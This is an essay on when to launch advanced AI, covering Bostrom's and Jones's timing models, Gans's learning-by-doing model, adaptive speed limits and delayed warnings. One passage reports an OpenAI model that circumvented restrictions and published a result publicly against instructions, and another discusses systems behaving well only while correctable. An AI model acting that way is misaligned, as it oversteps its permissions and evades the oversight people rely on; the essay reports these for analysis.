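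The economist Charles Jones (2023) also found in *The A.I. Dilemma* that longer lives matter more than anything else here. In his model, AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-off risk of extinction. If people's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their consumption, society should accept a risk of up to about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 or 3), the largest acceptable risk drops to 4.9 or 1.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption would raise these limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, they rise to 29 and 26.5 per cent, because the years of life gained offset the risk of losing years of life. Jones adds that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered. In an extension of the paper, Tom Houlden (2024) tested a six-month pause that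 cut the annual risk by 5 or 10 per cent. In most cases, the pause reduced welfare slightly because it postponed growth.

### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, once safety research has made the system less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate *m*₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one. Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe, *p*, at a proportional rate κ. Waiting a little longer therefore lowers the risk at a rate of κ*p*, but people go on dying at the rate *m*₀, and they miss the long lives that a successful launch would have given them. If future years count as much as present ones, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

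*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + κ).

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, κ is about 0.105 and the threshold *p*\* is about 19 per cent. A system's risk falls to that threshold after eight months if it starts at 20 per cent, and after about nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. The table gives *p*\* for each rate of safety progress, followed by Bostrom's waiting times.

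| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 1% | 69% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

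Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 0.1 per cent a year, waiting a year saves almost nobody from a catastrophe, while 2.5 per cent of the population dies. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, waiting until it is very low is worthwhile but takes less than two years. The longest waits are justified at intermediate rates of progress, when each year of safety work lowers the risk enough to justify the delay but the work takes many years to finish.

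The assumed death rate makes many of these waits too short. A constant rate of 1 in 40 implies that about 200 million people die in the first year, more than three times the 62 million who actually do. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, but most deaths will come late in that period, when today's population is older. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, using the current death rate of about 0.75 per cent a year, which Carlsmith used, lowers the threshold from 19 to 6 per cent. The wait from an initial risk of 20 per cent then grows from eight months to about eleven years, or a little less allowing for the ageing of the population. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, but the death rate matters most for delays of a few years, when the assumed rate is furthest from the actual one.

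Discounting the future also favours a longer wait, because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries ahead. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching is better than never launching then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

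Bostrom replies that superintelligence would probably make life better as well as longer. If life after the launch is twice as good, launching at once is again best in the same case, even with the 3 per cent discount rate. He then allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. With moderate risk aversion, it is best to wait 4.4 years.

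He concludes that these adjustments rarely lead to very long delays. For example, suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. With discounting, better lives and moderate risk aversion all included, a decision-maker should wait 8.4 years and then launch, even though the launch would still have about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

### A short pause at the end

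Bostrom next drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. Until superintelligence is technically possible, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, they can examine it directly, run it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He expects safety to improve quickly at that stage, then more slowly as researchers solve the easier problems.

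In one scenario, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after the capability arrives, at 25 per cent for the next year, at 5 per cent for five more years and at 2 per cent after that. An initial risk of 20 per cent would fall to about 10 per cent in the first 1.3 years, but only to 8 per cent over the following five. The best plan in that case is to pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The best pause is under four months if the initial risk is 5 per cent, and a little over six years if it is 80 per cent.

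If a year of safety work achieves more at this stage than earlier, that is a reason to reach this stage quickly. Suppose the capability is five years away, the risk is 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year until then, and the later phases are as before. A planner who could control the whole timetable would skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not recommend it as policy, partly because he sees more than a dozen ways a real pause could go wrong.

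The strategy assumes that developers can build a dangerous system and keep it under control while they study it. If creating the system is the irreversible step, as Scher and colleagues argue, a pause between creation and deployment comes too late, and developers can make the rapid safety progress that Bostrom expects only after they have taken the risk.

The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. If near-superintelligent systems doubled the death rate, for example by helping people make biological weapons, the best pause at an initial risk of 20 per cent would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine, without superintelligence, instead cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause at an initial risk of 50 per cent would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 at a lower discount rate. Readers of *Optimal Timing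 for Superintelligence* complained that it gives no probability for such a medical breakthrough. Others mentioned cryonics, preserving bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later, which might make some deaths during a delay reversible. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but he considers the social obstacles to cryonics formidable.

### Safety tests and the value of learning

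In the models so far, the decision-maker knows how dangerous the system is, and waiting helps only by making it safer. Bostrom's last model adds learning. When the capability arrives, the decision-maker considers seven probabilities of catastrophe equally likely: 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 per cent. Safety work lowers the risk as before, and developers test the system each time this work removes another fifth of the remaining risk. More dangerous systems are more likely to fail, so after each result the decision-maker revises how likely each of the seven starting probabilities is, then decides whether to launch or keep waiting.

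The best plan is therefore a policy for responding to evidence rather than a launch date fixed in advance. In the scenario just described, with the capability already available, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system's initial risk was 1 per cent and 8.9 years if it was 99 per cent. Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed-length pause for a decision-maker who starts with the same seven probabilities but runs no tests. The table shows four of his eight scenarios.

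| Years until the capability arrives | Yearly fall in risk before it arrives, and in the five-year phase after it | Pause without tests | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
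| 5 | 5% | 1.3 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

The gain in the last column is a quasi-option value, even though it appears in an argument for moving quickly. The column measures the value of the tests to the whole decision, but the two are equal here because the best plan without tests also begins with a pause in every scenario.

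Testing lengthens the average pause in four of the eight scenarios and shortens it in the other four. In the second row, a decision-maker without tests waits more than six years in case the system is dangerous, while one with tests can launch much sooner if the system keeps passing. Average risk at launch rises slightly, but the time saved outweighs this. The prospect of learning from tests is a reason not to launch immediately, but good results can then end the pause early.

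The gains are small partly because the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. In the first row, the tests would come after roughly two, seven and twenty months, and the next only after about six years. Better tests would be worth more, and real tests could also show researchers which problems to work on. Bostrom stresses that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

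### People who do not yet exist

Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, whereas a delay would only postpone the benefits that superintelligence could bring them. Bostrom argued in a 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*, that preventing extinction is therefore far more important than speeding up technology. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* traces the case against acceleration to that essay. Bostrom's 2026 models take a person-affecting view, which leaves future generations out. He defends this as a way to examine one part of a more complicated moral view, and says he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth.

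Giving future generations even modest weight greatly lengthens the wait before launch. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With an initial risk of 20 per cent falling by 10 per cent a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live 1,008 years, down from 1,120. Every wait in Bostrom's original table grew by at least four years, including in the cases that had favoured an immediate launch.

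A defender of acceleration replied in the same discussion that giving future people full weight is unacceptable, because there might be more than 10²³ of them and the interests of the eight billion people alive today would then count for almost nothing. The commenter also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. This is a serious objection to counting every possible future person equally, but it does not support giving them no weight. In the rerun model, limited concern for them is enough to justify waiting about a decade in some cases that are nearly urgent in Bostrom's model.

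The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model also ignores what existing people want. Most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and he expects they would refuse a chance to live to 1,000 if it carried even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. A developer who launched superintelligence would also impose the risk on everyone, whereas a surgical patient consents to the operation. Haggstrom therefore wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before any launch.

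Bostrom's answer to a similar objection is that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He expects people's concern for their families to roughly cancel out, since the young worry about their grandparents as the old do about their grandchildren. He also points out that people have conflicting interests in the timing. Those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. A vote could decide whose interests prevail, but some people would suffer an irreversible loss whichever side won.

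The model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because the risk to each individual is the same. Jones, whose model makes the same assumption, acknowledges that many people see an important difference between the two, which could justify more caution. Concern for existing people is also a reason to reduce the risk from AI, as well as a reason for speed. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that in most scenarios it would be worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing that risk, even if future generations counted for nothing.

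### The industrial revolution

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI and favours faster development, objects that the argument from option value would justify too much delay. He says that all actions are in some sense irreversible and that large changes tend to be harder to reverse than small ones, so the argument seems to amount to a general rule to delay large changes. Such a rule would have held back the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress.

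One reply is that a good outcome does not show that caution was a mistake at the time. In the earlier example, waiting is right even though the project has a 0.6 probability of turning out well. The reply is true but not sufficient, because a rule that would have delayed nearly every major advance in history would have done enormous harm overall.

The economic result on quasi-option value favours waiting only when usable information is worth more than the benefits forgone, so it does not support a general rule of delay. Delaying industrialisation in the eighteenth century would have had little quasi-option value, because nobody could have learned much about the effects of an industrial economy without building one, and no authority could have acted on the findings for the whole world. Industry also spread factory by factory, so governments could correct many of its harms later, for example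 by limiting working hours. A long delay would have prolonged poverty and early death for generations. Advocates of delaying AI have to show that AI differs in these respects, and not only that the change would be large and permanent.

A critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applied a similar historical test to Bostrom's own approach. Under the go/no-go sum, any generation with 40 years left to live should accept a gamble that offers more than a 3 per cent chance of 1,400-year lives and otherwise kills everyone. If an earlier generation had taken that gamble at those odds, humanity would probably have died out before anyone alive today was born.

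## The view that the risks can be learned only by building in steps

Some economists and AI developers think that people can't learn much about the risks of advanced AI without building it, just as nobody could have learned much about an industrial economy without building one. If they are right, a halt would prevent people from getting the information that was supposed to make waiting worthwhile. In the earlier numerical example, that would reduce the value of waiting from 6 to 1.2.

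OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives a developer's version of this view. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden break from earlier systems, so it initially withheld its early language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and therefore practises iterative deployment, which means releasing each system and using the experience to make the next one safer. If progress is continuous, the company writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI accepts that if progress were discontinuous, the lessons would come from treating today's systems with outsized caution. In an interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said more bluntly that the only appropriate way to address the risks is "to ship product and learn".

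### A model of learning by doing

The economist Joshua Gans turned this view into a formal argument in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), which mainly concerns social harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and disruption to education. Researchers can establish in a laboratory that a chatbot writes passable essays, but they would find it much harder to establish there whether pupils will lose motivation once they all have one, or gain more from personal tutoring. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, concludes that people who want a pause need to show that somebody will learn about the harms during it.

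In each of two periods, a planner chooses the share of the economy that uses AI, *x*₁ in the first and *x*₂ in the second. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. With prior probability μ, AI is harmful and full adoption also does damage *d* per period. Partial adoption scales both down. Since *d* is larger than *b*, a planner who knew that AI was harmful would not use it. The planner values second-period payoffs at a fraction δ of first-period ones.

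Harm can go unnoticed at first. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability *x*₁, so full adoption is certain to reveal the truth and no adoption reveals nothing. If no harm comes to light, the planner lowers the probability of harm from μ to

μ(1 − *x*₁) / (1 − μ*x*₁).

Let *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner with no prospect of learning adopts AI fully if μ is below *b*/*d* = 0.25, and otherwise never adopts it.

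Now suppose the planner can learn from adoption and can withdraw AI after bad news. Adopting fully in the first period is worth

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*,

because the planner bears the first-period risk but continues only if AI proves harmless. This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), which is about 0.39. For example, if μ is 0.3, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 from the second, for a total of 0.43. Even a planner who considers AI a bad bet on present evidence should therefore adopt it everywhere to find out. Waiting would be worth nothing, since AI would look just as unattractive a period later.

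### When adoption is final

Gans then assumes that nobody can reverse adoption, so *x*₂ cannot be less than *x*₁. If the planner would extend AI to the whole economy in the absence of bad news, the value of the plan is

(*x*₁ + δ)(*b* − μ*d*) + δμ(*d* − *b*)*x*₁(1 − *x*₁).

The first term is what the same plan would be worth if nobody learned anything. The second is the value of learning. The planner discovers that AI is harmful with probability μ*x*₁, and this spares the remaining 1 − *x*₁ of the economy a net loss of *d* − *b*. The second term is largest when half the economy has adopted AI. It is zero if *x*₁ is 0, because the planner discovers nothing, and if *x*₁ is 1, because no part of the economy is left to spare.

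Full adoption in the first period is now optimal only if μ is at most about 0.15. Above that, the best first-period share falls gradually to about 41 per cent when μ is just under 0.29, then drops straight to zero, because the expected losses from any plan that includes adoption outweigh the value of what the planner would learn. The table gives the best first-period share for several values of μ. Its last column replaces learning by doing with learning by waiting, which Gans calls lab learning and attributes to Acemoglu and Lensman. Under lab learning, researchers have a 50 per cent chance of discovering any harm before the second period, whether or not anyone uses AI.

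| Prior probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from solving the model directly. Two of the cutoffs differ from the formulas in Gans's 2024 draft. The draft has *d* − δ*b* in the denominator of the reversible cutoff, which would make the cutoff 0.61, but its algebra leads to *d* + δ*b*. The draft also puts the upper limit for irreversible adoption at 0.33. At that value, good news would still justify full adoption in the second period, but the plan as a whole is worse than never adopting AI.

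In the 20 per cent row, the best plan depends on where the harm can be discovered. If researchers can find it in a laboratory, the planner should wait a full period and adopt AI only if they find nothing. If the harm appears only in use, the planner should put AI into more than two thirds of the economy immediately. That plan is worth 0.43, whereas waiting a period and then adopting without any news is worth 0.18. Irreversibility still justifies some restraint, since the planner would adopt AI everywhere if withdrawal were possible.

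When the probability of harm is 35 per cent, a planner who cannot reverse adoption should stay out whether learning comes from waiting or from doing. With learning by waiting, a period in which researchers find nothing lowers the probability to 21 per cent, and the planner then goes ahead. With learning by doing, the probability stays at 35 per cent, so the halt becomes permanent. This may be the most serious difficulty for advocates of a temporary pause, because if nobody learns anything or makes the technology safer during it, the reasons for starting the pause are equally good reasons for never lifting it.

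In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Gans says that learning by doing "generally favours acceleration", especially if adoption is potentially reversible. The strength of this effect depends on the size of the damage. Even with reversible adoption, the prospect of learning multiplies the highest acceptable μ by less than 1 + δ, which is 1.9 here. If *d* were 400 instead of 4, learning would raise the cutoff only from 0.25 per cent to 0.47 per cent. A longer second period would make the information more valuable, since the planner could use it for longer. But over two periods, the prospect of learning does little to make the risk of a very large harm acceptable to someone who considers that harm even slightly likely.

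### Learning from a small test

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to adoption. If a small trial could reveal as much as a general release, there would be little reason to expose everyone. In the reversible case with μ = 0.3, a trial too small to do noticeable damage but certain to reveal the truth would be worth 0.63, compared with 0.43 for adopting AI everywhere.

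Guerreiro and colleagues build their proposal on this possibility. In their model, a test on *n* users produces information with probability (*n*/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes success certain and α is below 1, so each additional user adds less to that probability. If κ is a tenth of the population and α is ½, a test on 1 per cent of the population has a 32 per cent chance of producing information, whereas under Gans's assumption adoption by 1 per cent would have a 1 per cent chance of exposing a harm. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release a system or must test it on a limited group, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer doing something similar voluntarily.

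Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also calls for small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, and for institutions that make adoption easier to reverse. The main limitation, as his own examples show, is that some harms can be studied only in a large experiment. A trial with a thousand users may show that a system gives dangerous advice, but it cannot show what happens to an election or a labour market when everybody uses it.

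### Technology speed limits

In practice, regulators would learn in both ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine them in a model where a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in development or deployment. Information accumulates as the level of the technology rises and as time passes at a given level. The two sources can interact. For instance, a side effect may appear only after the technology has spent enough time at a high enough level, or new findings may change the interpretation of earlier results.

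The firm chooses a path that sets the technology's level at each date. Development is irreversible in that the firm can stop raising the level but can never lower it. Society gains from a higher level if the technology is beneficial and loses if it is harmful. The firm gains and loses when society does, but it is more willing to gamble because it captures a disproportionate share of the gains or escapes part of the losses. It also knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does.

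An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the level at each date. The regulator sets the cap to the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. As the regulator learns more, the cap can stay where it is after bad news or rise after good news. The firm may go more slowly than the cap allows but never faster, and it pays no tax for staying below it.

In Gans's model, with irreversible adoption and μ at 0.2, the regulator would cap adoption at 69 per cent in the first period and lift the cap in the second if no harm had appeared. A firm that bears only half of society's net loss if AI is harmful would like to adopt AI everywhere at once, so the cap restrains it. But if the firm's private tests raised its estimate of μ to 0.5, it would not adopt AI at all, even though the cap would allow it to. Society would benefit from this restraint, since it would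 lose more than the firm if AI were harmful.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this kind of cap gives society the best possible guarantee. Whatever additional information the firm has, and however inclined it is to gamble, society's expected payoff is at least what the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself. No other rule, including a tax, can guarantee more, because the firm might know exactly what the regulator knows, and then no rule can do better than the regulator's own best path. The harder part of the proof is showing that a firm with more information does no harm by falling behind the cap. Roughly, news bad enough to deter a firm that likes risk is bad enough that society should also want to slow down.

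The second theorem concerns regulators who cannot commit to a rule in advance, and it applies when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Of the rules that offer the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is then the only one that a regulator would never later have reason to replace with a rule that does at least as well in every case and better in some.

The "worst case" in these theorems is taken over the firm's possible information and preferences, not over the harm AI could do. The regulator and the firm share a prior probability that the technology is dangerous, and the regulator averages over that risk in the ordinary way. A regulator who considers the technology 1 per cent likely to be harmful will generally set a looser cap than one who considers it 20 per cent likely, and the theorems justify both caps.

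Koh and Sanguanmoo also don't say how high the cap should be or how anyone would enforce it. A cap that stays level for ten years is a pause, and one so high that no firm ever reaches it amounts to no regulation. Either could be the right speed limit, given some prior and some way of learning.

They also extend the model to cover time spent making a technology safer, and find that the theorems still hold, assuming that harms are no easier to mitigate at a larger scale. That assumption may sometimes be wrong for AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that stronger models can make safety research more productive, so a period of learning need not come before further development, although postponing it leaves people unprotected from the earlier hazards.

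Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the 2023 open letter's call for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems have since caused no significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. This is a fair point about the systems built so far, but it is weaker evidence about more capable ones.

### When the first clear signal is the catastrophe

Learning about the risks by building in steps is useful only if warnings come early enough for someone to act on them. The argument for this approach fails if the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe.

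According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), nearly all of learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any error. The paper proposes a system that instead asks a mentor for help, much as an AI surgeon might hand over to the doctor supervising it. This works because the mentor already knows how to act safely, but the first people to build a superintelligence would have no mentor who had done it before.

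A small change to Gans's model shows how the case for adoption weakens as warnings become less reliable. Suppose adoption is reversible, but only some harmful technologies show their harm in time, while the rest go on doing damage unnoticed. If all of them give a usable warning, the planner should adopt AI at any μ up to 0.39. The cutoff falls to 0.30 if half do, 0.27 if a fifth do, and 0.25 if none do, which is the same cutoff as without any learning. A planner who treats the absence of a warning as evidence of safety, without considering how often harmful systems give no warning, will therefore adopt too readily.

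Warnings can also arrive late. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study a planner who triggers a catastrophe by crossing an unknown threshold, but sees nothing until the catastrophe happens after a random delay. The "legacy of the past" is their term for the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. They apply the model to pandemics and climate change, but it also fits the worry that an AI developer could pass the point of no return without noticing.

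Suppose developers take ten steps, one a year. Each step has a 2 per cent prior probability of being the one that triggers a catastrophe, which would then take ten years on average to arrive. Before they start, the chance that one of the ten steps will trigger a catastrophe is 20 per cent. Just after the tenth step, if no catastrophe has arrived, the chance that one of the steps has triggered one is still about 14 per cent. If the developers then stop and another ten years pass without a catastrophe, the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

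When the results of a step take time to appear, a halt produces information because it lets the results of earlier steps come in. A record of safe steps is also less reassuring if developers took them in quick succession. Liski and Salanié find that the best policy can be to stop experimenting and resume later, but this depends on whether retreating would reduce the damage. If it would not, a planner who thinks a catastrophe is probably coming has less reason for restraint and may as well enjoy the benefits in the meantime.

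The blogger thezvi makes a related objection to iterative deployment in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that precautions that worked for one model may stop working for the next, and that people who respond to exponential progress only once they can see its effects will respond too late. OpenAI partly agrees, describing lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, but the two disagree about how much of the danger people will see in time to respond.

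### Which harms show themselves early

Many of the harms that Gans discusses, such as cheating in schools, deepfakes and the loss of particular kinds of jobs, appear while most of the damage is still avoidable, and people survive them. But an early sign of harm does not guarantee a remedy. Gans gives the example of social media, where concern about children's mental health is now widespread but the platforms are so ubiquitous that no simple regulation would solve the problem.

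Some failures of control have also served as warnings that people could act on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work unattended for very long periods. Tests before deployment had not revealed how it would behave when it met an obstacle. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it sometimes worked around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. It once published a result on a public website after its users had told it to share it only internally.

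OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish and can interrupt it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

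This is close to what advocates of building in steps hope for, and it also involved a pause. Limited use exposed a problem that testing had missed, and the company stopped until it had a remedy. The problem would have been hard to discover by studying earlier models, because they gave up when they met the same obstacles. For the same reason, the good behaviour of weaker models had not shown how a more persistent one would act.

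The published result was harmless, but OpenAI could not take it back. Although the company quickly closed the posting, other participants in a public contest had already seen the method, and a series of record-setting entries later used it. If the model had released something dangerous, the same monitoring would have detected the release but not undone it.

The warning was also unusually easy to read, because in one of the incidents the model said, both to its user and in its written reasoning, that it was trying to get around a safeguard. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that, like their mock dictator Bob, would behave well for as long as people could still correct it. If a dangerous system and a safe one would behave identically up to that point, developers could not tell them apart by their behaviour, however many careful steps they took. Building in steps can therefore reveal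 this danger only if some systems try to get around safeguards before they are able to hide it, or if researchers find a way to detect the intention before a system acts on it.

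## When the prospect of learning favours waiting, and when it does not

Suppose that useful information about AI risk will arrive whether or not anyone builds the next system. The 1974 result shows that developers should then commit to less today if their choice is all or nothing. If they can choose how much to commit, or if holding back also uses up something they can't recover, the prospect of learning can favour a larger commitment now.

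### Why all-or-nothing choices are simple

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) asked how expecting better information tomorrow should change a decision today, if today's uncertainty stays the same. For an irreversible all-or-nothing choice, the prospect of better information can only favour waiting. The proof requires no assumption about attitudes to risk, and Epstein calls it trivial.

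The argument works because there are only two options and one of them makes all later news useless. The comparison is less clear for a planner who can develop any share of the land, since developing 40 per cent and developing 50 per cent both leave some choice open. The decision then depends on how better news changes the value of developing slightly more. It is further complicated if today's choice affects tomorrow's welfare directly, as when pollution accumulates, and not only through the options that remain. If benefits are proportional to the developed share, the difficulty disappears, because the planner does best by developing either all of the land or none of it.

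### Epstein's condition

Let *x*₁ be today's commitment, *x*₂ tomorrow's, and *z* the unknown state of the world. Let π stand for the probabilities that the decision-maker assigns to the states after hearing tomorrow's news. The best expected payoff from then on is

J(*x*₁, π) = max Σᵢ πᵢ U(*x*₁, *x*₂, *z*ᵢ),

where the maximum is over the values of *x*₂ that *x*₁ still allows. If commitment is irreversible, for example, *x*₂ cannot be less than *x*₁. Today's decision-maker chooses *x*₁ to make the average of J over all the possible news as large as possible. At the best *x*₁, the marginal value ∂J/∂*x*₁ therefore averages zero.

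Better information spreads the possible values of π further apart without changing their average. Useless news leaves a probability of 50 per cent where it was, while conclusive news moves it to 0 or 100. Spreading values out lowers the average of a concave function and raises the average of a convex one, which gives Epstein's theorem:

- If ∂J/∂*x*₁ is concave in π, better information lowers today's commitment or leaves it unchanged.
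- If ∂J/∂*x*₁ is convex in π, better information raises today's commitment or leaves it unchanged.
- If it is neither, the direction is indeterminate, because some kinds of news would raise the commitment and others would lower it.

In a concave case, a planner chooses what share of an economy uses a new technology. The ideal share today is 100 per cent. Tomorrow it will be 100 per cent if the technology proves safe and zero if it does not, and the two are equally likely. The loss in each period is half the square of the gap between the actual share and the ideal one, and nobody can reverse adoption. The planner should adopt the technology in 75 per cent of the economy if no news is coming, but in only 67 per cent if tomorrow's news will show whether it is safe. If *x*₁ is today's share and π is the probability tomorrow that the technology is safe, a little more adoption today is worth min(0,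 π − *x*₁) per unit tomorrow. This value is zero if the planner would expand anyway; otherwise, it is more negative the worse the news is.

A convex case reverses this result. A health authority orders vaccine for an epidemic that may never come. A larger order keeps its options open, because it can discard doses later but cannot order more. If today's ideal stock is zero and the losses are otherwise the same, the authority should order 25 per cent of the full requirement if it expects no news and 33 per cent if it expects news. An extra dose is worth max(0, π − *x*₁), where π here is the probability of an epidemic.

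The indeterminate case arises when the planner in the first example can pay to undo adoption. Suppose that withdrawing the technology from the whole economy costs *c*, and withdrawing it from part of the economy costs proportionately less. Then, however bad the news, the loss from an extra unit of adoption cannot exceed *c*. This floor on the marginal value makes it neither concave nor convex.

| Cost of undoing full adoption | Best share today, no news coming | Best share today, conclusive news coming |
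|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 70% |
| Nobody can undo it | 75% | 67% |

If undoing a unit of adoption costs 0.2, a planner who will learn nothing knows that some of today's adoption will have to be undone tomorrow, when the ideal share averages 50 per cent. That planner counts the full 0.2 against the last unit adopted. A planner who will get new information expects to incur that cost only half the time, and so adopts more today. The prospect of learning favours restraint only when undoing a unit costs more than 0.5.

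Karl-Göran Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, also finds that the prospect of learning can favour waiting or count against it when people can restore a resource at a constant cost per unit. Mäler suggests this may explain why serious scholars have disagreed about whether uncertainty over climate change calls for lower emissions today.

Even where the condition holds, learning changes today's choice only if both good and bad news are possible, as Graham-Tomasi points out. If every possible message would lead the planner to expand, or every one would make the planner wish to retreat, the best commitment today is the same as it would be without any news.

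### When restraint is irreversible too

Climate economists have faced this problem because both emissions and the spending that cuts them are hard to reverse. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, argues that a society that expects to learn more may wish to emit less today in case the damage proves severe, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary. According to Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Kolstad found that faster learning lowers early emissions if none of the cost of control is sunk, but that the effect is ambiguous if part of it is.

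Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that the difficulty does not depend on sunk equipment. They found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions, so his theorem does not determine whether the prospect of learning favours higher or lower emissions now. In some cases it favours higher emissions, although several economists had argued that the irreversibility effect justified larger cuts if better information was coming.

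Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a hypothetical policy that ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton of accumulated pollutant does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will become either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The pollutant decays at 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Adopting the policy today has a net present value of $0.5 billion, but waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage turns out to be high is better. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

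| Assumption changed | Better course | Advantage over the other course |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | $87 million |
| Pollutant decays at 1% a year | Adopt the policy now | $162 million |
| Society can recover 90% of the policy's cost | Adopt the policy now | $98 million |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | Wait | $506 million |

The second row somewhat overstates the role of irreversibility, because a pollutant that decays more slowly also does more total damage, which raises the conventional net present value from $0.5 billion to $1 billion. The third row isolates irreversibility better, since it changes only how much of the policy's cost cannot be recovered. In the last row, greater uncertainty strengthens the case for postponing the environmental policy, because society would regret the expense more if the damage turned out to be zero.

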